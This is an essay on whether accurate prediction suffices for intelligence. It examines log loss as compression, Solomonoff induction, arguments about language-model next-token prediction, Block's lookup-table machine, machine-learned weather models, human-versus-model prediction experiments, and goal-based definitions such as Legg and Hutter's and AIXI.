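Log loss, the penalty that developers reduce when they train a language model, is also the length of a message. Suppose that a lighthouse keeper reports the weather every day in 0s and 1s, and that there are four possible reports: dry, showers, heavy rain and snow. With two digits for each, eight days take 16 digits. But if half the days are dry, a quarter have showers, and heavy rain and snow each account for an eighth, the keeper can do better with these codes:

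| Weather | Probability | Code | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Showers | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Heavy rain | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No code is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where each day's report ends. Eight typical days (four dry, two showery, one of heavy rain and one of snow) now take 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 digits.

The length of each code equals the base-2 log loss of a forecast that gave that weather the probability in the table. For snow, −log₂(1/8) is 3. (Using base 2 only changes the unit, since one binary digit equals about 0.69 in natural logarithms.) When the probabilities are not all powers of 1/2, a technique called arithmetic coding encodes the whole message at once, and the length of the result is within two binary digits of the total log loss.

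Better forecasts shorten the message further. The sender and receiver both have the reports from earlier days, so they can run the same forecasting program on them and make a new code each morning. If the program gave a probability of one half to whatever weather came each day, the eight days would take only 8 digits. Conversely, giving snow a three-digit code amounts to assigning it a probability of one in eight, so a good compression method implies a good set of forecasts.

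This gives the sufficiency thesis some support because compressing varied material means finding its regularities. The receiver needs the forecasting program as well as the message, so a fair count includes the length of both. A program that stored the weather for those eight days would need no message, but the program itself would have to include the full record. The total can be short only if the program uses some pattern in the weather.

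Williamson suggests thinking of a language model that has only been through pre-training as a slightly lossy compression of the internet. He also gives a formula for how the loss falls as developers scale up:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A N^(−α) + B D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and L∞ is the entropy of the text, which no predictor can beat on average. A, B, α and β are positive constants. More parameters shrink the middle term and more text shrinks the last one, so researchers can estimate in advance how much better a bigger model will compress. The formula does not predict which regularities the model will find, and Williamson notes that little theory explains why the formula holds.

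Agüera y Arcas appeals to a different kind of compression. He imagines a bacterium with a hundred receptors, each either occupied or empty in any millionth of a second. That comes to 100 million binary digits per second, about ten times as many as high-resolution video needs. The bacterium doesn't need to know which receptor caught a molecule, so it can add them all up and be left with a million digits. It doesn't need the exact timing either, so it can count the molecules over a whole second, which takes only a few digits. Unlike the lighthouse keeper's codes, this count permanently discards most of the data. The bacterium can do this because only some of the data bear on its survival. But every detail adds to a predictor's log loss, whether or not it matters to anyone. So the mathematical link between prediction and compression does not explain how a system selects what is worth predicting.

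### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a method that can learn to predict any series of 0s and 1s that a computer program could generate. Imagine tossing a coin to choose each digit of a program and then running the result. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the series x. Once x has appeared, the method gives a probability for the next digit. For a 1, this is

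M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

The coin produces any particular n-digit program with probability 2^(−n), so short programs get more weight than long ones. Suppose only two programs fit the series so far. One is 20 digits long and would print 0 next, and the other is 25 digits long and would print 1. The shorter program is 2^5 = 32 times as probable, so the method gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

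Now suppose that the series comes from a source that gives each series x the probability μ(x), and that a program of K digits can imitate this source, using further coin tosses for anything random. The first K tosses spell out that program with probability 2^(−K), and from then on the computer behaves just like the source. Therefore, for every x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x)

and, taking logarithms,

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K

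The left-hand side is the method's total log loss. It exceeds the loss of someone who knew the source from the start by at most K digits, however long the series goes on. Solomonoff later derived a limit on errors in the probabilities themselves. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the differences between the method's probability for a 1 and the true probability at each step, then the expected value of their squares, added up for ever, satisfies

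e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + … ≤ K (ln 2) / 2

For a source that requires a 1,000-digit program, the limit is about 347. Each error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so on average the method makes fewer than 35,000 errors of that size in an endless series.

No computer can carry out this method. If one could, a second program could compute the method's forecast for each digit and print whichever digit the method gave the lower probability. Since a program generates this series, the method should eventually give each correct digit a probability close to one. But it never gives the correct digit a probability above one half, which is a contradiction. By the same reasoning, every predictor that a computer can run does no better than a coin toss on some series that a computer can generate.

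The practical obstacle is finding out which programs fit the data. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and Turing's results from the 1930s imply that no general procedure can identify them. A computer can improve its estimate of M(x) by running more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how far off the estimate is.

Solomonoff's method is the ideal predictor across the widest possible range of series, so nothing could be more intelligent under the predictive definition. The theorem does not establish whether the method is intelligent under the goal-based definition, because it is not about goals. It does show one way a predictor can succeed on any series a computer could generate. The method uses many programs, and one of them reproduces the source of the series. Several defenders of the sufficiency thesis think a language model must do something similar.

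### The argument from difficulty

The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Williamson's example of a missing symbol in a geometry proof illustrates this, since a reader can name the right point only by following the geometry. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor, who thinks in silence and then gives an answer that nobody has given before. A model that could predict the answer the first time it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

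Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, adds that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He was arguing against the belief that a model trained on human writing can never become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "91, 7, 13". The writer only had to pick 7 and 13 and multiply them, but anyone predicting the list sees 91 first and has to find the factors. This is easy for 91. With primes of 300 digits, a computer can do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for today's computers to recover the primes. Yudkowsky also argues that people make mistakes without trying, while predicting which mistakes they will make requires knowing them well.

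These examples suggest an argument in two stages, the first about predictors in general and the second about actual language models:

1. What comes next in a text often depends on the people, events and experiments that produced it.
2. A system can reach a low enough log loss on a wide range of text only by modelling what produced it.
3. Anything that models so many different people, events and experiments well is intelligent.
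4. Therefore, whatever predicts a wide range of text accurately enough is intelligent.
5. Training can bring actual language models to that level of accuracy.
6. Therefore, training can make actual language models intelligent.

Step 4 is the sufficiency thesis applied to text. It could be true even if step 5 were false and no language model ever became accurate enough.

Step 1 is true of some text but not all. Alongside the geometry proof, Williamson prints the opening of a 1909 book on algebra by Mary Everest Boole, about a monkey called Genius, and hides one word. The passage gives so little information that a reader can only make reasonable guesses. In cases like this, the word has a cause, here whatever Boole was thinking, but the preceding text contains no evidence of it. A predictor can do no better than spread its probability over the likely words, which takes a feel for English but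 little knowledge of Boole.

### Whether low loss requires a model

Step 2 is more doubtful. Modelling the source of a text does help to predict it. In 2017, according to The New Atlantis, Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that it had learned to track whether the reviewer was pleased or angry. Training favours such features because they lower the loss, but this doesn't show that a low loss requires them.

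What counts as a "low enough" loss matters, because two models with the same average loss may differ in whether they follow the proof. Suppose a page of geometry has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss on them is 2, for a total of 2,000. A model that works out the hidden symbol and gives it a probability of 0.99, where a weaker model gives it 0.1, lowers the total loss by ln 9.9, or about 2.3, which is roughly a thousandth of the total. The weaker model could make up the difference by predicting commas slightly better.

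Ward A, a commenter who replied to Yudkowsky, gives a related example with the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of…". People want to know whether a model can name the country, but training gives equal weight to the word "rainy". The commenter concludes that tests built around human interests underrate language models, which do well on them almost as a side effect. But this equal weighting also makes average loss a poor guide to how well a model handles the few tokens that take understanding.

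In some cases a model of the source would not help with prediction. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Imagine web pages that give a hash first and then the text it came from. A comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that a system could write flawless pages like these by choosing a phrase, computing its hash, and printing the hash before the phrase. This method would almost always fail to predict somebody else's page, because the system would almost never choose the same phrase. Training would instead push the system towards giving every possible character of the hash the same probability. With 16 possible characters, its loss would be ln 16, or about 2.8, per character. It would then generate hashes that do not match their texts, even though no feasible predictor could score better.

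Another commenter correctly objected that computing hashes would still help if the writer had only a few likely phrases to choose from. With ten candidates, a predictor could hash each in advance and see which one matched as the characters appeared. So whether a low loss requires a model of the source depends on how much the context reveals and whether a shortcut predicts as well. Step 2 is true if "low enough" means lower than any available shortcut could reach on tokens where a model of the source makes a difference, but false if it means only a low average over the whole internet.

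Even when a predictor needs a model of whatever produced a text, that may not be a model of what the text is about. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed comparing two ways of using a language model to forecast how a news story will turn out. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second approach gives better answers, then some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, and these steps lead to true conclusions for the same reasons as they do for people. Christiano expected that a perfect predictor would have little use for such copying. But he thought that AI would transform the world well before it came near that limit, so how far real systems depend on copying would remain an empirical question. A system that reasons by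 following human steps might still be intelligent, since most people learned long division by following steps they were taught.

### What a task's difficulty shows

Yudkowsky called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task developers train these models on is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, replying on the same forum, accepted that nothing about the task stops models at the human level, but denied that its difficulty shows what they will learn. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, which is impossible, and this tells us almost nothing about their abilities.

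Kulveit added that human brains face a task that is just as hard, because they partly work by predicting what their senses will receive. A friend of his had analysed data from the particle collider that found the Higgs boson, and the friend's brain needed some model of the collisions and the detectors to predict what the screens would show. Predicting one's own senses perfectly would require understanding everything that anyone can understand. Nobody concludes from this that people understand everything, so we should not conclude it about language models either. Both have limited resources, and what they understand depends on how they divide those resources among the things they might predict. A clever but limited predictor would not put much effort into a list of random numbers. It might predict somebody's systematic mistakes by imitating the process that leads to them, and treat random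 mistakes as noise.

Christiano made the point with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would mean breaking the encryption, and in that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program could win a third of its games by choosing at random. To learn something about the program, we need to know how well it plays, not how hard it would be to play perfectly.

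In the discussion under *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the idea of a human ceiling. Another commenter defended him, arguing that training pushes a model towards perfect prediction however far away it is, because any small improvement lowers its loss, even after it has passed the human level on some kind of text. A sceptic replied that there was no reason to think existing designs, with a realistic size and amount of training text, could ever become that good.

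Both can be right, since a reward for improving does not guarantee improvement. Agüera y Arcas agreed with his interviewer from Poggio Lab on a similar point about the mathematical series that Norbert Wiener used in early cybernetics. These series could approximate almost any function, as neural networks can, but this did not show what a machine using them would learn. Step 5 is therefore an empirical claim about particular systems. Models have become far more capable since that discussion in 2023, but developers no longer rely on prediction alone, so the improvement is not clean evidence for the power of prediction. Williamson credits post-training with turning a raw next-token predictor into something that can write code and do mathematics.

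### Whether such a model amounts to intelligence

According to step 3, being intelligent is nothing more than modelling enough of the world well enough. The harbour computer models one tide gauge and seems unintelligent, so the range of things a system models must matter a great deal. Williamson makes a weaker claim, only that a very good predictor has "some sort of understanding". A system could understand geometry and much else and still lack something intelligence requires, such as the ability to act on what it knows.

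Agüera y Arcas rejects any gap of this kind, and his reviewers have noticed how much he has to include as a result. *Is AI intelligent?*, Goodall's largely sympathetic review, describes his central proposition as crude on the surface but more radical than it looks, because he uses "prediction" to mean a process of completing patterns that is found in all living things. To illustrate his idea of function, she notes that half a rock is still a rock but half a kidney is no longer a kidney. She then asks whether a kidney, an amoeba or a leaf has intelligence.

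Agüera y Arcas told Poggio Lab that it makes little sense to deny intelligence to mushrooms and bacteria, since they model their environments even though they have no neurons. A kidney is only part of an organism, but it keeps the blood within safe limits by adjusting how much salt and water it retains in response to signals from the rest of the body. By the standard he applies to bacteria, it would be hard to deny that a kidney has a trace of intelligence. The drawback is that calling something intelligent then conveys very little, and the interesting differences are all of degree. Carnap would have allowed a scientific term to depart this far from ordinary use if the change proved fruitful. Agüera y Arcas thinks it is fruitful because it removes the puzzle of how intelligence could have begun abruptly with the first brains.

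Some critics object that a machine might predict perfectly and still not really be intelligent. He gives the functionalist reply that an artificial kidney that does everything a kidney does is a kidney. The comparison works for kidneys because nearly everyone already agrees that anything that does a kidney's job is a kidney. Critics of language models don't agree that intelligence can be defined by what it does, so the comparison illustrates his view without giving them a reason to accept it.

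Functionalism also leaves open which function intelligence is. A functionalist could define intelligence as achieving goals in many environments, as Legg and Hutter do, and deny that accurate prediction is enough. And if two functions are equivalent whenever their outputs match, a stored list of all a person's answers would be as intelligent as that person.

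## Accurate predictors that seem to lack intelligence

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds conversations only by looking up replies in a stored list. Its makers can make the replies as good as they like, but few people would call the machine intelligent. If a list can also predict successive states perfectly, it seems to be a counterexample to the thesis that such prediction is enough for intelligence.

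### Block's conversation machine

Block imagined programmers who write out every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep that party consistent, they might model its replies on Block's Aunt Bertha. A machine stores these conversations. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence. After the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

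Block imagined a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing Test whatever the judge typed, though it only matches strings. He concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

He was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, but a list can store forecasts as well as replies. Suppose a table lists every possible text of 100 tokens and, for each one, the correct probability of every possible next token. The table meets every condition for forecasting except correcting its own errors, and a forecaster doesn't need to do that. No predictor that sees only the same 100 tokens could have a lower average log loss.

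With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, the number of entries is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store one entry, the table would fill 10^390 universes. Most entries would be for gibberish, but such lists would be unmanageable even without them. For his own machine, Block considered a conversation of 100 sentences and supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. That gives 10^1,500 possible conversations.

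### Whether it matters that the table could not exist

Block argued that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could ever build the table, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence simply is accurate prediction, no possible universe could contain one without the other, so a single conceivable exception would refute the claim. Block imagined a universe where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the machine's tapes might fit inside a human head.

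Agüera y Arcas says that prediction and intelligence are the same thing, so he must either accept that the lookup table would be intelligent or give up that claim. A more cautious defender could limit the claim to the actual world. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, recounts that Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing this way. They argue that Turing never defined thinking, so his test only has to work in the actual world.

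The corresponding claim about prediction is that any sufficiently accurate and wide-ranging predictor that could exist in our world is intelligent. Prediction is then still a test for intelligence, but as a reliable sign of it instead of its definition. Defenders of this claim must explain why the sign is reliable. The natural explanation is that a predictor small enough to exist can't store every answer, so it must achieve its accuracy some other way.

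*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets out a reply of this kind. To explain how a compact program could converse like a person, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. A lookup table, however, grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, since each extra token multiplies the number of entries by 50,000. The paper calls the reply extremely interesting because whether a system has a mind would then depend on this difference in growth, but it does not endorse or reject the reply.

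No language model can be a table like this, because there are too many possible texts to list. But this doesn't show that a model reasons, since it might combine a modest store of phrases with some tricks. Block suggested such a hybrid, with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words such as "father".

McDermott thinks that tricks of this kind would hardly help. He estimates that a complete table for an hour's conversation would have about 10^17,500 branching points, and argues that shrinking it to a feasible size without spoiling the conversation would require serious research into language and reasoning. If he is right, a program that used enough of these tricks to converse well might no longer be clearly unintelligent.

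### Whether the intelligence belongs to whoever filled the table

A different reply is that the table's intelligence belongs to the people who wrote it. Block agreed. He compared his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance in the man's games comes from the grandmasters. Likewise, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

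Block denied that any intelligence a machine shows must belong to its programmers. If engineers built a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is her own although her parents did much to produce it. He also thought the lookup table would be no more intelligent if it had come together by chance, without programmers. In his view, it is unintelligent because matching strings is such elementary processing.

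Under this reply, something unintelligent can still predict accurately, and intelligence also depends on where the accuracy comes from. The reply therefore leaves the objection to the sufficiency thesis unanswered.

McDermott tries to defend a criterion based on outputs by denying that the lookup table is clearly unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a person's mind. Automatic rewriting rules could turn it into such a table without anyone composing the replies. Programmers often replace a calculation with its stored results to make a program faster, and McDermott regards the table as an extreme case of this. He argues that if we would credit the original program with a mind, we cannot simply assume that the table lacks one.

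One could object that the thinking happened earlier, when the table was made. A pupil who copies a calculator's answers onto a card and reads them out in a test is not doing the sums. McDermott would say the comparison should be with the whole table, not its reader, but the card does not do sums either.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends judging by behaviour in another way. It argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This argument is harder to apply to the table of forecasts, which by construction gives the right probabilities for every text it covers.

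### Weather models

Machine-learned weather models exist, so nobody can dismiss them as impossible, and they literally predict the next state. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that forecasts 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. The paper writes the probability of the coming weather as a product, as in the chain rule, with each six-hour period depending on the two before it. Using two periods serves the same purpose as using two heights for the falling stone.

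*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) presents a much smaller model. It represents the weather as 82 quantities, such as temperature, humidity and wind at various altitudes, at each of 29,040 points around the globe. The model predicts this state 12 hours later, then uses its prediction as the next input, so 30 steps give a 15-day forecast. Randomly switching off parts of its network at each step lets it produce 51 different forecasts from the same starting point. The spread between them indicates how uncertain the weather is.

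Cheon trained the model on weather up to 2018, tested it on 2022, and compared its forecasts with those the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes by running a physics-based model many times. The score measured how far the forecast probabilities were from what happened. Cheon's model did better on 96 per cent of 570 combinations of quantity and lead time, and its average error over the first ten days was 8.3 per cent lower. Five days ahead, its average forecast put Typhoon Hinnamnor 112 kilometres from its actual position, while the European Centre's was 351 kilometres out. The error of FGN, another machine-learned model, was 6.3 per cent below that of Cheon's model.

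Yet Cheon's model, like the harbour computer, forecasts only one kind of thing. Even skill at forecasting weather may not transfer from one place to another. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) describes a model that learned from a special set of United States data, which improved its forecasts there. The improvement did not carry over to Europe, and the paper explains that nothing in the training would have made it do so.

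A defender of the sufficiency thesis could reply that such a model understands something about the weather. Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow fastest in unstable regions along the mid-latitude storm tracks. Cheon found that the differences between the model's forecasts also grew fastest there. The correlation with a standard measure of instability was 0.91, although nothing in the training specified this pattern. This fits the argument that accurate prediction requires modelling whatever produces the data.

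But few people would call something intelligent for understanding only one subject in this way. Weather models are therefore good counterexamples to the claim that accuracy alone is enough for intelligence. They do not refute the predictive definition, which also requires accuracy about a wide range of things.

### People against small language models

A small language model has predicted text better than people, though predicting text might seem a better measure of intelligence than predicting the weather, because text covers a wide range of subjects. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested 60 participants on random passages from a collection of web pages. The participants guessed the next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it. They were right in 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3,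 then a leading model, was right 56 per cent of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every participant.

Practice didn't quickly improve people's scores. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap between people and models, since the gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. It may also have shrunk for other reasons. For example, this filter often removed rare names, which the models were better at predicting.

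Developers train models to assign a probability to every possible next token, not just to name the most likely one, so a second experiment estimated people's log loss. Since nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token, 54 people saw the beginning of a text and two candidates for the next token, one from the original and one from a small version of GPT-2. They then estimated the probability that a given candidate was the original, choosing from 11 options between 1 and 99 per cent.

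Enough comparisons of this kind determine the probability that a person gives to the right token. If there are only two alternatives, and someone thinks each is half as likely as the right token, they give the right token a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people did worse than the small GPT-2, which had 117 million parameters. This estimate is rougher than the first result because it covered only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people may be bad at stating probabilities even when they know the language well.

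The models that won these contests were much worse than people at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones. Knowing a huge number of facts also helps in predicting web pages. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly think the models' wider knowledge may confound the comparison with people in this experiment. They add that a model could win the contest and still be bad at planning.

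If next-token accuracy tracked intelligence, GPT-Neo-125M would be more intelligent than all 60 participants, which hardly anyone would accept. This comparison does not strictly refute the sufficiency thesis, because its defenders can say that these models were not yet accurate enough. But the participants were even less accurate, so by that standard their predictions of text would not show intelligence either. Anyone who equates intelligence with prediction therefore has to count other predictions too, such as where a ball will land or how a friend will take bad news.

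### Breadth and the lack of a single scale

Requiring accuracy about many kinds of things disqualifies a weather model and gives people credit for what they predict outside text. But breadth is hard to measure, because the result depends on how much each subject counts. Suppose one forecaster scores 90 out of 100 on weather and 40 on text, while another scores 50 on weather and 70 on text. If both subjects count equally, the first forecaster has the higher average, 65 to 60. If text counts double, the second does, by about 63 to 57.

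Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, start from a version of the goal-based definition of intelligence and argue that no way of weighting goals and environments is the right one. There are so many of both that any single score depends on arbitrary decisions about which to include and how much each should count. Using humans as the standard does not help, because we also have a peculiar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. We learn languages easily but cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

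Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect artificial intelligence to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, does not show that a machine has broad abilities, and that one bizarre mistake does not rule them out, just as our susceptibility to optical illusions does not show that we are unintelligent. By the same reasoning, the small models' victory at guessing tokens on web pages shows only that they were better at that one test.

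Their argument is a stronger objection to ranking all systems than to saying that some are intelligent. A system that does better than another at everything ranks above it under any weights, and a system can be so broad that every reasonable set of weights counts it as intelligent. The sufficiency thesis can therefore be restated as "accurate prediction over a broad enough range is sufficient", though "broad enough" has no exact threshold. However, Block's table would still qualify, because it covers every subject that anyone can write about in 100 tokens.

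### Efficient learning

One way to exclude the table is to judge a system by how it acquires its skills. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, experience and the difficulty of generalising.

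Skill is how well the system performs a task, and scope is the range of tasks on which we judge it. Priors are whatever the system has before it starts learning, whether from evolution or programmers. Experience is the practice and data it receives after that. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it will face differ from the ones it has practised on. Roughly, a system counts as more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill on tasks that are hard to generalise to, and less intelligent if it needed extensive priors or experience to do so.

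Suppose two people become equally good at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after a thousand. The first has learned far more efficiently, unless she had already spent years playing a game with almost the same rules, in which case much of her skill came from her priors, the knowledge she started with. Chollet takes priors and experience into account because developers can otherwise give a system almost any level of skill by building in more knowledge or supplying more data.

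Block's table is the extreme case of skill that comes from enormous priors, because its makers put in every answer beforehand and it never learns. Cheon's model did learn, but only about weather, and from 40 years of records. The definition may also reverse the ranking in the token-guessing experiment. The participants had presumably read far less text than GPT-3's training data contained, so their 29 per cent might reflect more efficient learning than its 56 per cent, though the experiment did not measure this.

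After this repair, a system's accuracy at one moment is no longer enough to show that it is intelligent, because how it became accurate also matters. The thesis can survive as a claim about learning, that whatever quickly learns to predict a wide range of things is intelligent. Solomonoff's ideal method would do well by this standard, because the total error it makes while learning is limited. But Chollet's definition covers skill of any kind, so anyone who wants to restrict it to prediction needs a separate argument that no other skill matters.

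### Economy of computation

Another repair requires a system to find its answers efficiently. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Block reports that Dennett defended a similar definition, in which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. This definition excludes the lookup table, and Block welcomed it as a concession because it judges a system partly by its internal processing rather than by its outputs alone.

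He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system must avoid the explosion completely, humans may fail, since our brains may only postpone it long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a cleverly trimmed version of his machine might pass.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes economy measurable. Let N be the number of independent outputs that a system can produce, meaning outputs that do not help to predict one another, and let C be the number of binary digits needed to describe the system. Its intelligence density is

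I = log₂ N / C

For a table of 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, N is 10^400, so log₂ N is about 1,300. Storing all the replies takes about 10^403 digits, which makes the density about 10^−400.

The density of ordinary long multiplication keeps rising as the numbers get longer, because the same short description covers more and more cases, whereas a table has to grow with every case it covers. Choi estimates that the single-digit times table and the rules for carrying take about 800 binary digits to describe. Two n-digit numbers can form about 10^(2n) pairs, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 6.6n, so the density is about 6.6n/800. This is 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit numbers. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject when its density rises without limit in this way, and otherwise has at best memorised or computed particular answers.

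By this standard, language models and human brains know things, but so do a multiplication program and a chess engine. Requiring economy excludes the table but admits programs as narrow as a weather model, so a defender of the sufficiency thesis would also have to require breadth. Choi's measure also leaves out accuracy. If a system produced endless wrong answers from a short description, Choi would call it poorly calibrated, not unintelligent. A defender of the thesis can add the measure as a condition on accurate predictors, but cannot use it to show that accuracy matters.

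The measure also leaves out the time and working memory that a program uses. A short program that searched blindly for a million years before each answer could have a high density, although Newell and Simon's condition would exclude it. Having a short description and using little computation are separate requirements, and a lookup table whose entries are easy to find fails only the first.

The strongest surviving version of the thesis combines these repairs. It counts a predictor as intelligent if it is accurate over a broad range, learns efficiently and does not rely on vast storage or blind search. Block described a computer that might challenge even this version. It simulates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in her body, and so types whatever she would type. It could converse on any subject she could, and would adapt to new experiences as she would. Since it solves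 the same equations repeatedly, it may need no more equipment to simulate a year than an hour.

Block thought that this machine would not be intelligent because it would be calculating the paths of particles, not thinking about philosophy, though he admitted that his argument was incomplete. A functionalist could answer that the simulation reproduces the steps of her thinking as well as its results, so the thinking takes place in the computer too. Both sides can agree on how accurately the machine predicts what she will type, so measuring that accuracy would not settle their disagreement.

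## Whether prediction is enough without goals, action or explanation

The strongest version of the sufficiency thesis counts a system as intelligent even if it only forecasts. Many people would also expect an intelligent system to choose what to do, and perhaps to understand why things happen, but a perfect forecaster might do neither.

### Measuring intelligence by goals

Legg and Hutter worked out the goal-based definition in detail in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Before proposing it, they surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011). In a shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they explain that the range of environments in which an agent can achieve its goals matters because an intelligent agent has to cope with situations that nobody could fully anticipate.

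To make goals measurable, Legg and Hutter borrowed a method from animal research. Nobody can tell a rat what its task is, so experimenters give it food when it does the right thing. Similarly, each environment in their definition sends the agent a number, called the reward, after every action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. They acknowledge that an agent tested this way may score badly because it never worked out what the task was.

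An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are 3 and 6 digits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other scores about 0.102. An agent that earns 0.4 and 0.9 scores only about 0.064, although its unweighted average is higher.

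Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They point out that Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test, already does this. Test-takers see a series of shapes and choose which comes next, and the right answer continues the simplest pattern. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that no way of weighting environments is the right one also applies here. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The measure is also purely theoretical, since nobody can test an agent in every possible environment.

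### How AIXI adds choice to prediction

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. In an abstract quoted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), he explains that it combines decision theory with Solomonoff's method of prediction. Decision theory identifies the best action for someone who knows the true probabilities. AIXI works without them, so it uses decision theory to select actions based on probabilities from Solomonoff's method, which predicts well even when the true ones are unknown.

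*Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the full rule, which covers the agent's whole lifetime and lets later rewards count for less. If the agent has only two actions left and both rewards count equally, it should choose the first action, a₁, that makes this quantity largest:

Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) (r₁ + r₂) ξ(e₁, e₂ | a₁, a₂)

The agent senses e₁ after its first action and e₂ after its second, and these include the rewards r₁ and r₂. The forecast, ξ, gives the probability of sensing e₁ and e₂ if the agent takes actions a₁ and a₂. The sums average over what might happen, and "max" means the agent will choose the best action it can at the second step.

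Suppose a red button gives a reward of 1 now and 1 more at the next step. A blue button gives nothing now but opens a panel with two switches, one worth 5 and the other worth nothing. AIXI calculates that it will flip the better switch, so it assigns a value of 5 to the blue button and 2 to the red one, and presses blue.

Solomonoff's contribution is all in ξ, which makes the forecasts. If we removed the rewards from the rule, the forecasts would be just as good, but the agent would have nothing to maximise. The same perfect predictor can also be used for opposite goals. If we put a minus sign in front of the rewards, the agent would still press the blue button, but would then flip the worthless switch to avoid being rewarded.

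Acting also creates a difficulty that prediction does not. Solomonoff's method receives the next digit whatever it predicted, so any error is always revealed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts out nearly certain that opening a door brings endless punishment, it will never open the door and never learn that it leads to a garden. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI implicitly balances exploring against collecting rewards it already knows about. But according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), with some starting probabilities AIXI never comes to act optimally. The limit on Solomonoff's prediction errors therefore does not guarantee good decisions.

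### Perfect forecasts without a decision

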